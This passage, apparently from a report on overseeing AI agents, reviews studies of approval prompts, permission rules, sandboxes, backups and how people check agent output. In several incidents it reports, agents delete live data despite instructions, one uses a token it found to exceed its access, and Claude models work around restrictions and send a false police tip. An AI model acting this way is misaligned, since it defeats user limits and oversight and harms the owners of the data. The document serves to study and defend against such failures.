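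Some of these approvals may not have been errors. Most people were happy for the assistant to call the airport, and a user who knowingly approves an extra action has arguably extended the task. But the approval rates are still 32%, 40% and 61% when the call is excluded. Some approvals also contradicted what participants had said before the simulated day about how an assistant should handle similar actions. In the group with rules, 56 prompts concerned actions for which the participant had answered "never", and participants approved 24 of them.

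Yan's data can't show why people who had set rules approved more. Fatigue from too many prompts is an unlikely reason, since this group saw fewer prompts than the group that approved everything. Perhaps setting the rules made participants feel they had already dealt with the risk, but that is a guess.

The categories also made it hard to write a better rule, because three of the four contained both required and out-of-scope actions. "Never spend money" would have blocked the ride to the airport, and "allow" would have let the agent buy the lounge pass. A spending limit high enough to allow the required $35 ride would also have allowed each of the unwanted purchases, which cost $12 and $25. Only a narrower rule, such as one naming the ride, could have separated the required purchase from the unwanted ones, and such a rule is close to a scope statement.

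But coarse categories are only part of the explanation. Both actions in the private-information category were out of scope, so "never" would have blocked them without interfering with the task. Only 10 of 35 participants chose it, while 23 chose "ask" and two chose "allow". Participants couldn't know in advance which actions the category would cover, so choosing "ask" was understandable.

Participants' sense of control was high, but neither it nor their ratings of effort or understanding differed reliably between the group with rules and either of the other groups.

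The study has several limits. No participant's money, messages or files were at risk, and the simulation covered a single day. Yan is the only author, so an independent repetition would be especially valuable. Yan first assigned people to the groups at random, but later added recruits to the rules group alone to bring its size closer to the others. Those recruits didn't create the result, because the adjusted gap between rules and approving everything was already 25.0 points among the first 94 participants, only 16 of whom set rules. The three arrangements also differed in several ways at once, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of writing a rule.

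The result is weak evidence about the checker's quality. The checker referred every out-of-scope action to the user, which is the best it could have done, but users approved 46% of them.

### How often Claude Code users approve

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of approval prompts. A later Anthropic article, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), put the figure at 97%. The usual explanation is approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention because they see too many requests, but a high approval rate alone doesn't prove it. If 97 of every 100 proposed actions are safe, a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97. The same users did reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them.

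Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence because the right answer was known. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The permission checker in Claude Code blocked 89% of the same commands.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop fits approval fatigue, although testers who click through prompts quickly may also be more likely to reach the fiftieth. Fatigue can't be the main cause of the misses, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Reducing the number of prompts might therefore help less than it would if fatigue were the main cause.

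Yan's participants blocked 59.6% when they saw every action, more than four times the testers' rate, though the two studies differ too much for a direct comparison. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, and the participants' only job was to decide whether to allow it. More than a third of the actions were out of scope, so participants often had reason to refuse. Anthropic's testers had coding work to do and saw a single bad command among many routine ones. The earlier research on automation found that people miss failures under these conditions.

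The testers also had little to lose, because they weren't working on their own projects and approving the planted command didn't run anything dangerous. Developers might be more careful with their own files. Anthropic was also making the checker the default when it published these results, so it had an interest in how the comparison came out.

Anthropic examined real user sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, looking for serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database. It found such harm in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the checker. However, users choose their own mode and may prefer manual approval for riskier work, so the checker may not explain the whole difference.

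Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit code inside the project without a check, and a separate model checks most other actions. That model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. After the model blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code resumes prompting the user for approval.

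An earlier version of the checker missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent overstepped, and blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary ones. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change without meaning that it could overwrite the project's shared history. The cleanup tasks described earlier showed that clearer limits in the request help with this.

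Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice assumes a much more careful review than its testers gave.

### Why people stop noticing warnings

Computer security research describes a similar problem in web browsers. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023) summarizes brain-imaging experiments on habituation, the decline in people's response to something they see repeatedly. The brain's visual response to a security warning dropped at the second showing and kept falling with each repetition, more than it did for ordinary software screens. Attention recovered after a period without warnings, and changing a warning's appearance slowed the decline.

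These experiments measured attention, not whether people made safe choices. *I'm trying not to get hacked* (2026) reviews behavioral studies and reports that most of the quantitative ones found that users dismissed security and privacy notices more often than they should. Some of the researchers attributed this to habituation, and others to users misunderstanding the warning or the system behind it. Showing fewer prompts may help users who have stopped looking at them, but not users who look and can't tell what the command does.

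People ignore some kinds of warnings more than others. In 2013, Firefox and Chrome users clicked past fewer than a quarter of the warnings about malicious websites. Chrome users clicked past 70% of the warnings about faulty security certificates, which appeared more than twice as often and could come from harmless configuration mistakes. Approval prompts for agents are more like the certificate warnings, since they appear often and nearly always concern something harmless.

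A warning's design can also steer people who don't understand it. eWeek's *Google Study Shows Users Fail to Understand Security Warnings* describes research by Google and the University of Pennsylvania that used graphics to promote the safest choice. Many more users followed the advice, but few understood the threat. This approach works only if the software can identify the safest choice. Coding agents often show prompts because the product can't identify it, and Yan's prompts recommended neither answer by design.

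### What practitioners do with permission requests

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About half (47.7%) said they read permission requests carefully, while 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said the agent kept asking for similar permissions, and "after that, I stopped caring."

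Others described time pressure. One interviewee said that having to click every ten seconds defeats the purpose of being faster. Another said they approved requests without much thought when rushing to deliver. Salerno and colleagues conclude that software shouldn't treat repeated approvals as a stable preference. A product that turned a tired user's clicks into a standing "allow" rule would keep allowing those actions even after the user was alert again.

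In the survey, 76.6% of practitioners said they check more carefully when an agent wants to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% do so when a request is unexpected. Nearly all (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access. These habits are sensible, but they can fail when a harmful action looks ordinary. For example, reading a file can expose a password even though it changes nothing on the disk. Most respondents recognized this risk, and 61.7% said they would never grant access to sensitive data, but a prompt doesn't always show which files a command will read.

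These answers all describe what people think they do. In the same survey, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, which is hard to reconcile with the 13.6% of testers who refused a dangerous command. The samples and settings differ, so the contrast doesn't prove that respondents were wrong about themselves, but their self-reports are weak evidence that they would catch a bad request.

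*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 about seven types of agent action. Of these developers, 64% often approved at least one type without close review. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Some of these approvals may be reasonable, because much internet access is harmless.

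Developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code weren't clearly more careful about approving its actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Code review can't replace checking actions before approving them, because the finished code doesn't show everything the agent did.

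Developers who inspected the exact lines an agent had changed were less likely to approve four types of action without checking them, including destructive commands and changes to live systems. This is only a correlation, and cautious people may simply be more careful about both code changes and approvals.

Developers who knew about the dangers of agents were not more careful. Of those aware of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. This doesn't show that warnings about incidents make people careless, but it gives little reason to expect that reading about incidents will improve how people answer approval prompts.

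When a user denies a request, agents commonly look for an alternative, which is often useful. One of Salerno's interviewees refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on by another route. The interviewee couldn't tell whether that route respected the refusals. A user who objects to the aim and not just the command needs to say so, for instance by telling the agent not to change the customer table in any way.

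### When users stop answering prompts

Many developers avoid prompts by setting very broad rules. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version of Claude Code in June 2026 had written a rule allowing some shell commands (typed instructions to the computer). It reports that 5% allow any such command, and another 43% allow programs such as Python to run whatever they are given. The second kind of rule is hardly stricter than the first, because a Python program can delete files or send data over the internet. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips all permission checks.

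The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* covers an earlier Anthropic analysis, in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, a share that rose with experience. Experienced users may have learned which tasks are safe, or they may have grown tired of the prompts. The usage figures are consistent with either explanation.

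These developers wrote rules that decide too many cases, including some they probably never considered, while Yan's participants made the opposite mistake and wrote rules that decided almost none.

Prohibitions can leave gaps too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, including some that described weaknesses without confirmed harm. Many rules match the text of a command, so an agent can get the same effect with a different command. If a rule blocks "rm", the usual command for deleting files, the agent can still delete files with a short Python program. In 77 of the reports, commands got around restrictions on the agent's built-in tools. Users may also remove a rule because it is too strict. One Cursor user switched off delete protection so the agent could clear out duplicate files, and the agent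 later deleted 90% of the project.

Zhong and colleagues judged that problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't give enough information for a sound decision (some reports had both problems). The figures show that uninformative prompts have contributed to real trouble. One request to run "python3 setup.py", for instance, looks like a routine installation, but approving it authorizes whatever code the file contains. The figures can't show how often prompts fail, because people rarely file a report when a prompt works.

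### When a prompt is likely to help

No study has separately varied how often agents' prompts appear, how they are worded and how hard they are to judge. Existing evidence suggests a prompt is most likely to help when it is rare, specific and about an action the user can judge.

When prompts are rare, users' attention has time to recover between them, and each prompt stands out from routine work. But rarity alone isn't enough, as the testers' misses early in a session showed. A user can make prompts rarer without losing protection by setting "allow" for narrow, easily reversible actions, such as formatting code, "never" for actions that none of their tasks should need, and "ask" for everything else.

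A specific approval prompt names what the action will affect and how. While repairing the login page from the earlier example, an agent might ask to run a script called "fix_accounts.py". The user could make a better decision if the prompt said that the script would delete 214 rows from the live customer table. Users usually can't change how a product words its prompts, but they can deny the first request and ask the agent to list what the script will change. Because the agent writes that list itself, a user who has reason to doubt it would have to read the script.

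The user also needs to know enough to recognize a bad action. Yan's participants were most likely to refuse the public post about their travels, which anyone can judge without technical knowledge. Even a clear prompt about deleting 214 customer rows is of little use to someone who doesn't know whether those customers are still active. In that case, a colleague who knows the data should answer the prompt.

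In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, live or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous. When nobody available can judge a command, approving it adds no protection, so it is safer to deny it or let it run only where it can't reach anything valuable.

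## Limiting the agent's access and keeping backups

If a command runs where it can't reach anything valuable, the user doesn't have to judge correctly whether it's safe. The instruction "don't touch the customer database" works only if the agent reads, remembers and obeys it, but if the agent doesn't have the database password, the database software will reject its requests.

Dhuri's experiment, described earlier, used both a rules file and a filter. The filter blocked the few forbidden requests that an agent sent despite the rules. Without the filter, the service's only protection would have been the agent's compliance with the rules.

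### What each measure does

The simplest measure is to have the agent work on a separate copy of the files. For example, an agent asked to repair a login page edits a duplicate of the project, and the user transfers only the changes they want to keep. If the agent deletes a colleague's unfinished work in the duplicate, the original is still intact. The copy has to include everything the agent can change. If the copied code still connects to the live customer database, the agent can still damage customer data.

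A sandbox is an environment in which the operating system, or a simulated computer, blocks access to files and networks outside a fixed boundary, whatever command the agent uses. It can also replace many approval prompts, because the user has less reason to review each command when none can affect anything outside the boundary.

A sandbox protects only what its settings cover. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes running automated monitors over records of the company's recent internal evaluations. In evaluations run inside the company's sandbox tooling, the monitors found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach something it wasn't supposed to. They did find that models had used mistakes in how staff configured sandboxes, though none of these cases compromised an outside system. Ordinary users have less expertise than Anthropic's staff, so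 faulty settings are probably a bigger risk for them than an agent that breaks out.

Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens a program uses to prove it has permission. A narrow credential covers only the task, so a token for the login repair might let the agent restart the test server but not delete storage. Keeping the agent out of production (the live system that customers use) extends this limit to a whole environment. Both measures block a forbidden action when the agent attempts it. They may also lower the exposure rate, since an agent that never encounters the live database can't confuse it with the test one.

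Spending limits cap what an agent can buy or consume. Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, ran up $607.70 in extra charges in three and a half days on a $25-a-month plan with the coding service Replit, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). Lemkin didn't mind, but a user whose agent was repeating the same steps without progress, the most common complaint in the Reddit reports, would want the charges to stop. A spending limit won't stop an agent from deleting data, because a deletion costs almost nothing.

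Backups don't prevent any error. They reduce the damage, by an amount that depends on how often the user makes them. If a deletion is equally likely at any moment, then:

**average work lost = time between backups ÷ 2**

Restoring from a daily backup loses an average of 12 hours of work, and restoring from a quarterly one loses about six weeks. These averages apply only if the backup survives. If the agent's credential can also delete the backups, one mistaken command can destroy the data and the backups together.

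| Measure | Lowers exposure? | Stops the action? | Reduces the damage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copy of the files | No | No | Yes, the error stays in the copy |
| Sandbox | Not directly | Yes, if the target is outside | Yes, errors inside can't spread |
| Narrow credentials | Possibly | Yes, if no broader credential is within reach | Yes, fewer objects are at risk |
| No access to production | Possibly | Yes, for live systems | Yes, only test data is at risk |
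| Spending limit | No | Only once the money runs out | Yes, for costs |
| Backups out of the agent's reach | No | No | Yes, if recent and restorable |

Most of these measures affect the catch rate or severity, whereas a scope statement mainly affects exposure. Unlike approval prompts, these measures also keep working when the user is tired or absent.

### Three incidents

In three widely reported incidents, an agent deleted data although someone had given it instructions that should have prevented this.

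| | What the user had told the agent | What the agent could reach | Measure most likely to have changed the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | To make no changes without permission, during a freeze | The live database, which also served for development | A separate development database |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | To do a task in the staging environment, under safety rules | A token that could delete live storage and its backups | A token limited to staging, and a recent backup held elsewhere |
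| Email, February 2026 | To suggest deletions and wait for approval | A real inbox, with the power to delete | Mail access without permission to delete |

The Replit incident also involved Lemkin, who was building an application for SaaStr, a community for software founders. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent wiped live data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during what Lemkin called a "code and action freeze". The freeze was only an instruction, and Lemkin wrote two days later that products like Replit had no way to enforce a freeze. The agent broke it again seconds after that post.

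According to SaaStr, the eleven warnings in capital letters that many retellings mention were about unauthorized code changes, not the deletion. The incident therefore isn't evidence that an agent deleted a database after being told eleven times not to. SaaStr says the biggest problem was the shared database, and admits that nobody there had realized development and production used the same one. With a separate development database, the same mistaken command would have destroyed test data instead.

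Replit responded by separating the two kinds of database automatically. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reported that the change was then in beta and would reach users without any action from them. This is more useful than advice because it also protects people who don't know which database their agent is using.

Lemkin recovered the data, although the agent had said this was impossible. The Stack pointed out that Replit's introductory documentation already described a rollback feature that covered database changes. An agent's report on whether a loss is permanent can therefore be as unreliable as its other reports. Users would do better to practice restoring a backup before they need one.

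At PocketOS, the agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6. It hit a credential mismatch during its staging task, found a token for the hosting company Railway in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume holding production data, according to VPNCentral's *Claude-powered Cursor agent deleted PocketOS production database in 9 seconds*. The founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion under the username lifeof_jer in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. A single request removed the database and all volume-level backups.

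The agent afterward listed the safety rules it had broken. This suggests that it had rules to follow, but a model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted. The account also comes from Crane, who suffered the loss and blamed both vendors for it. The main facts about access are less open to dispute, since the token evidently could delete live storage.

PocketOS first had to rely on a three-month-old backup, according to Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups*. Railway later restored the lost data from its own off-site copies. It also broadened a policy that delays deletions by 48 hours, as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reported. This delay gives people time to notice an error without having to judge a command in advance.

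The safety researcher whose agent deleted email was Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab. Yue had asked OpenClaw to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to." It deleted more than 200 messages, TechBriefly (2026) reported. The agent had performed well for weeks on a test inbox. According to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*, Yue believes the larger volume of real mail triggered compaction, in which the agent summarizes a long session. That would fit the finding that summaries often omit limits, but it is Yue's own diagnosis.

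Yue's attempts to stop the agent were also only instructions. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that Yue sent it instant messages ordering it to stop, then ran to the computer when they failed. Letting the agent read and label mail but not delete it would have prevented the loss. Being able to cut off its access from a phone would have reduced the loss.

These incidents show that such failures can happen, but not how often. People publicize disasters, but not the cases where a token's permissions were too narrow to delete anything, so the number of similar tasks that ended well is unknown. Three cases also can't show how much a measure would reduce errors overall, even where it would clearly have changed the outcome.

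*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found four incidents in which Claude gained unauthorized access to outside systems. These figures don't give an error rate for ordinary users. The transcripts came largely from tests and training, an initial scan passed only 9.2 million of them on for closer review of possible internet access, and the search was for a much more serious kind of error than a deleted file.

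### When an agent works around a restriction

In October 2026, Anthropic described less severe cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. During tests and the company's own work, Claude models ran commands on an outside server, submitted a sensitive form, reached restricted data and got around limits on their browsing tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

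The Fortune article *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that most of these actions were forms of what Anthropic calls persistence, in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" when it can't complete a task. The PocketOS agent did something similar when its first credential failed. Adding a restriction won't necessarily lower the exposure rate, because it can prompt the agent to try another route. Leaving a powerful token in a file the agent can read is especially risky when the agent's own credentials give it limited access.

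Users can remove unused credentials from the folders an agent can read. They can also tell the agent to stop and report when it lacks access. The agent may not follow this instruction, as with any other, but the instruction at least gives it an acceptable way to end the task.

One of Anthropic's cases had a different cause, a gap in the agent's instructions. Claude Haiku 4.5 was supposed to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages, and it sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't rule out submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The police website marked the tip as spam. Anthropic discovered the tip 72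 days later, too late to count as catching the error.

Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior. It is also changing how it trains its models but, as Bot Mutiny reported, concedes that for now this won't be enough by itself. Anthropic removed access even though it trains the model and writes the instructions. That decision is the considered judgment of people who know the system well, but it doesn't show how many errors the suspension prevents. Most people who use a browsing agent couldn't do the same, because the agent needs the internet to do its job.

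### Recovering after harm

A backup can restore deleted files, but it can't retrieve a message that went to the wrong people. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies how well an agent can clean up after such errors. In one scenario, an agent has posted a spreadsheet of sensitive employee information in a public chat channel. To recover, it deletes the message, checks who still has access, shares the file in the right channel and tells the people affected what happened.

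They define the best recovery as the one people would value most among those that end safely:

**best strategy = arg max E[*R*(τ)], provided that the final state is safe**

Here τ is the sequence of states and actions during the recovery, *R* is a score for how well that sequence matches people's preferences, and E is the expected value. The condition rules out a fast, polite recovery that leaves the spreadsheet public.

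To estimate *R*, the researchers collected 1,130 comparisons in which people chose between two written recovery plans. People tended to favor quick, narrowly targeted plans over thorough ones, but they often disagreed. On the 130 pairs that two people rated, agreement was only 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A single scoring model therefore can't satisfy all users.

The researchers then trained a small model on these choices. For each task, the model scored ten candidate plans, and an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked from the highest-scoring one. On BackBench, a set of 50 recovery tasks on simulated desktops, human judges preferred this version to the ordinary agent an estimated 67% of the time. A version that used written criteria instead of the trained model beat the ordinary agent 61% of the time.

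These are preferences between two attempts, so they don't show what share of the harm either agent undid. The study also assumed that something had already detected the harm, which is often the hard part. PocketOS noticed its missing database quickly, but Anthropic took more than two months to find the false tip. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some damage is irreversible and that better recovery could reduce the incentive to prevent harm. An agent that recovers well is useful alongside a backup but is a poor replacement for one, particularly if the agent that caused the problem also assesses it.

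### What the limits cost

Access limits take time to set up. For the login repair, the user might have to create a test database with invented customers, make an account that can reach only that database, check that the project's settings point to it, and remove old tokens from the folder. If the setup took two hours and served 100 tasks, it would average 72 seconds per task. For a single small repair, the setup could take longer than the repair. It also requires knowledge that many users lack, as the shared database at SaaStr showed.

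Some tasks need wider access. A fault may appear only with real customer records, and an agent without internet access may be unable to download software it needs. Copying real records into a test database lets the agent reproduce the fault but creates another place from which the records could leak. Users who often meet such obstacles may switch off the protection, like the Cursor user described earlier who disabled delete protection.

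One compromise is to have the agent write and test a change on a copy of the system, then have a person back up the live system and run the change there. Another is to grant the agent wider access for one task and withdraw it afterward. Both take more effort than leaving a powerful credential in place, so they make most sense for changes that would be hard to undo.

The limits also don't prevent mistakes inside the permitted area. For example, the agent could repair the login page by making it accept every password. It would stay within every limit if it edited only the permitted file, used only the test database and spent almost nothing. The backup would be intact, but nobody would have a reason to restore it. The error would do no harm until the user accepted the change and released it to customers.

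## Checking the agent's work, and how confident people feel

A user who checks the finished work can still catch errors that the access limits allow, such as a login page that accepts every password, but people sometimes miss them. An agent made by Lovable, a service for building apps, wrote an access check that "allows the people it should block." According to *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), nobody noticed, and the fault reached more than 170 apps. A single case can't show how often people miss such errors, so researchers have given people faulty work and recorded how many found the errors.

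### Silent defects in finished code

The main experiment in *Looks Fine to Me*, from October 2026, tested 36 people who could program in Python. Each completed six short tasks with a coding agent that edited their files directly. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had an obvious fault that made the automatic checks fail, and a comment that exposed the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect that passed the checks. The code had to pass the checks before participants could hand in each task, but the instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functions.

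Participants found and fixed the silent defect in 28 of the 71 usable tasks that had one, a catch rate of 39%. Few of the misses came from participants doing nothing, as the table shows.

| What participants did | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required checks | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could expose the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect from that evidence | 30 |
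| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed another two defects without going through all these steps.

The largest drop was between the number of tasks in which participants checked something and the number in which they checked something relevant to the error. In one task, the code had to add up each member's charges, but the agent's version ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code would not necessarily have exposed this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed it, because the total should then be zero. In five of the 71 tasks, participants saw a result that revealed the error but didn't realize what it meant.

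The catch rate depended heavily on the defect. Participants caught the refund error in 9 of 12 tasks, but only 1 of 12 caught an error that merged two back-to-back classes. The 39% is an average over six defects in short exercises, so the rate in ordinary work could be much higher or lower. Several participants said they would have checked more carefully if the stakes had been higher.

More skilled programmers resolved more of the silent defects. Beginners resolved 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents had no clear relationship with catching defects, so people who often delegated work were not clearly better at checking it.

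After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done, and their catch rate then rose from 28% to 51%. They made extra checks about as often as before, but more of those checks led them to recognize the defect. Learning that hidden faults existed may have helped them choose better checks, though practice with the tasks could also explain the improvement.

A visible failure may also make people more alert for a short time. When a silent defect came directly after a task with an obvious fault, participants resolved it in 12 of 24 cases (50%). When one task with correct code came in between, they resolved 1 of 11 (9.1%). The second figure comes from only six people, and resolving two more defects would have raised it to 27%. Overall, participants resolved silent defects about as often after an obvious fault (40%) as before one (39%), so any benefit probably faded quickly.

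### Confidence and accuracy

Participants' confidence was almost unrelated to whether they had missed a defect. In 34 of the 43 tasks with an unresolved defect (79%), they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence in the first round was 4.30 when they had resolved the defect and 4.12 when they hadn't. It hardly changed in the second round, even though they had just seen their earlier results.

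Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more useful, but only when each rating was compared with the same person's usual rating. Sixteen participants resolved one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking 0.93 points higher for the one they resolved. A user who has checked less than usual may therefore have good reason to look again, even if they feel confident.

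Time spent on a task was a better indicator than confidence of whether participants had resolved the defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they resolved it and 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it. But anyone who found a defect also had to repair it, so the gap overstates the extra time spent checking. Another five minutes also might not have helped the people who missed the defect, since they could have spent it rerunning the same example.

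High confidence in wrong judgments also appeared in a larger experiment. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge whether assertions written by a language model correctly described short functions. An assertion is a line of code that stops a program if a stated condition is false, so a reviewer can read it instead of the full program. The programmers correctly judged 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and their confidence was about 4 out of 5 for both.

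Half of the assertions in the experiment were incorrect, so these figures make it possible to estimate how much a programmer's approval is worth. The programmers approved 74% of the correct assertions and, by implication, 51% of the incorrect ones:

**chance that an approved assertion is correct = 0.74 ÷ (0.74 + 0.51) ≈ 59%**

Approval therefore raised the chance that an assertion was correct from 50% to only 59%. If 90% of the assertions had been correct, approval at the same rates would have raised the chance from 90% to about 93%.

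Explanations in plain English brought no overall improvement. Poor explanations led to less accurate judgments than good ones, yet they raised confidence from 3.99 with no explanation to 4.25. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 wrote the assertions. Newer models probably write fewer incorrect ones, which would leave fewer errors to catch but wouldn't necessarily make the remaining ones easier to see.

*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found that AI assistance increased the workload of reading code for people at every level of experience. The proposed reason is that readers still had to understand the code and also compare the AI's output with their own understanding.

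### Watching the agent and reading its record

A user who watches the agent work can, in principle, stop an error before it takes effect, but only if they can see what the agent is doing. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* describes another case, in which Claude Cowork was tidying a desktop and the user couldn't see which files it was removing. A folder with about 15 years of family photos disappeared.

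*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested simulated live supervision on manipulative websites. Each of 16 sites used one trick to steer visitors, such as a box already ticked to share their data. Twenty-two people did eight tasks themselves and supervised OpenAI's Operator on eight others. They supervised by watching recordings of Operator, which they could pause, or skip if they disagreed with an action.

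Tang and colleagues report that supervision made people less likely to fall for the trick in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their table shows improvements in ten tasks, ties at 100% in four and worse results in two. Some improvements were large. For example, people avoided the pre-ticked box in 33% of cases when working alone and 80% when supervising.

However, this comparison is between people working alone and people with an agent, so much of the improvement may come from Operator. In an earlier test without a supervisor, it avoided the trick in 11 tasks and stopped to ask for confirmation in the other five. Supervisors also avoided some tricks by ending the task whenever Operator did something unexpected, which left the work undone.

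Supervision also had drawbacks. Participants said they had noticed nothing manipulative in 66% of the tasks they supervised, compared with 59% of those they did themselves. Many looked only at the item the agent had chosen, and one said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones." Eight described switching back and forth between the agent's written plan and its actions, and 13 had to guess why it had made a choice. Some were frustrated when the agent chose between several reasonable options without consulting them.

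Most users won't watch an agent continuously, so they may have to rely on the trace, a record of its steps that often includes screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people use traces. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company, who worked with a browsing agent called Magentic-UI.

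In the first study, one task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts produced a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth ticket price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer.

The second study compared three ways of summarizing a trace. Participants who saw a flowchart of the agent's steps recognized 39% of the wrong answers. Those who saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions recognized 65%, but took longer. The tasks differed between the summaries, so the comparison is only suggestive. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. Approving a sensible plan can mislead users in the same way.

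For the final study, the researchers linked the requirements and assumptions to the matching parts of the trace. They wrote these annotations by hand, based on the agent's own account of its work. Each participant judged eight answers, four with the ordinary trace and four with the new display. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments that were correct | 73% | 77% |
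| Time taken when participants spotted a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when they accepted a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Judging by the published averages, participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and the small gain in accuracy came entirely from two correct answers that they rejected with the ordinary trace. The time saving could easily be chance in such a small study, and the rise in misplaced confidence only just reached statistical significance. A clearer record may be more pleasant to read, but this study gives no reason to think it helps people catch more errors.

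### Experience and knowledge of the task

Anthropic's June 2026 analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions covers far more people than any of these experiments. Anthropic sells Claude Code, and it used a Claude model to interpret the sessions. The table separates what the company counted from what the model inferred.

| Finding | Basis |
|---|---|
| Each request led to about 5 actions by the agent in typical novice sessions and 12 in expert ones | Action counts from the sessions, but expertise levels inferred by the model |
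| Users made about 70% of the decisions on what to do and 20% of those on how to do it | Inferred by the model |
| At least partial success in 77% of novice sessions and 91–92% of those rated intermediate or higher | Inferred by the model |
| Whether the work later proved correct or useful | Not observed |

Users therefore leave most of the detailed decisions to the agent, and would have to check the result to find a bad one. Expertise also seems to help when something goes wrong. Among sessions with clear signs of trouble, such as errors or failed tests, 4% of novice sessions and 15% of expert ones ended with firm evidence of success. Users abandoned 19% of the troubled novice sessions without producing any code, compared with 5–7% of troubled sessions at other skill levels. Experts' troubled sessions also tended to involve more valuable work, so these figures may understate their advantage.

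The expertise ratings reflect users' habits as well as their knowledge. The model based the ratings partly on whether users gave precise directions and whether they checked and corrected the agent appropriately.

Success with firm evidence doesn't rule out silent defects, because passing tests and saved code both counted as evidence. Every missed defect in *Looks Fine to Me* had passed its automatic checks. One of Anthropic's more encouraging results is that, in sessions that produced code, people in software jobs succeeded with firm evidence 34% of the time, and people in other jobs 29%. But someone who isn't a programmer may be nearly as good at getting a program that appears to work and still be much worse at finding a hidden fault.

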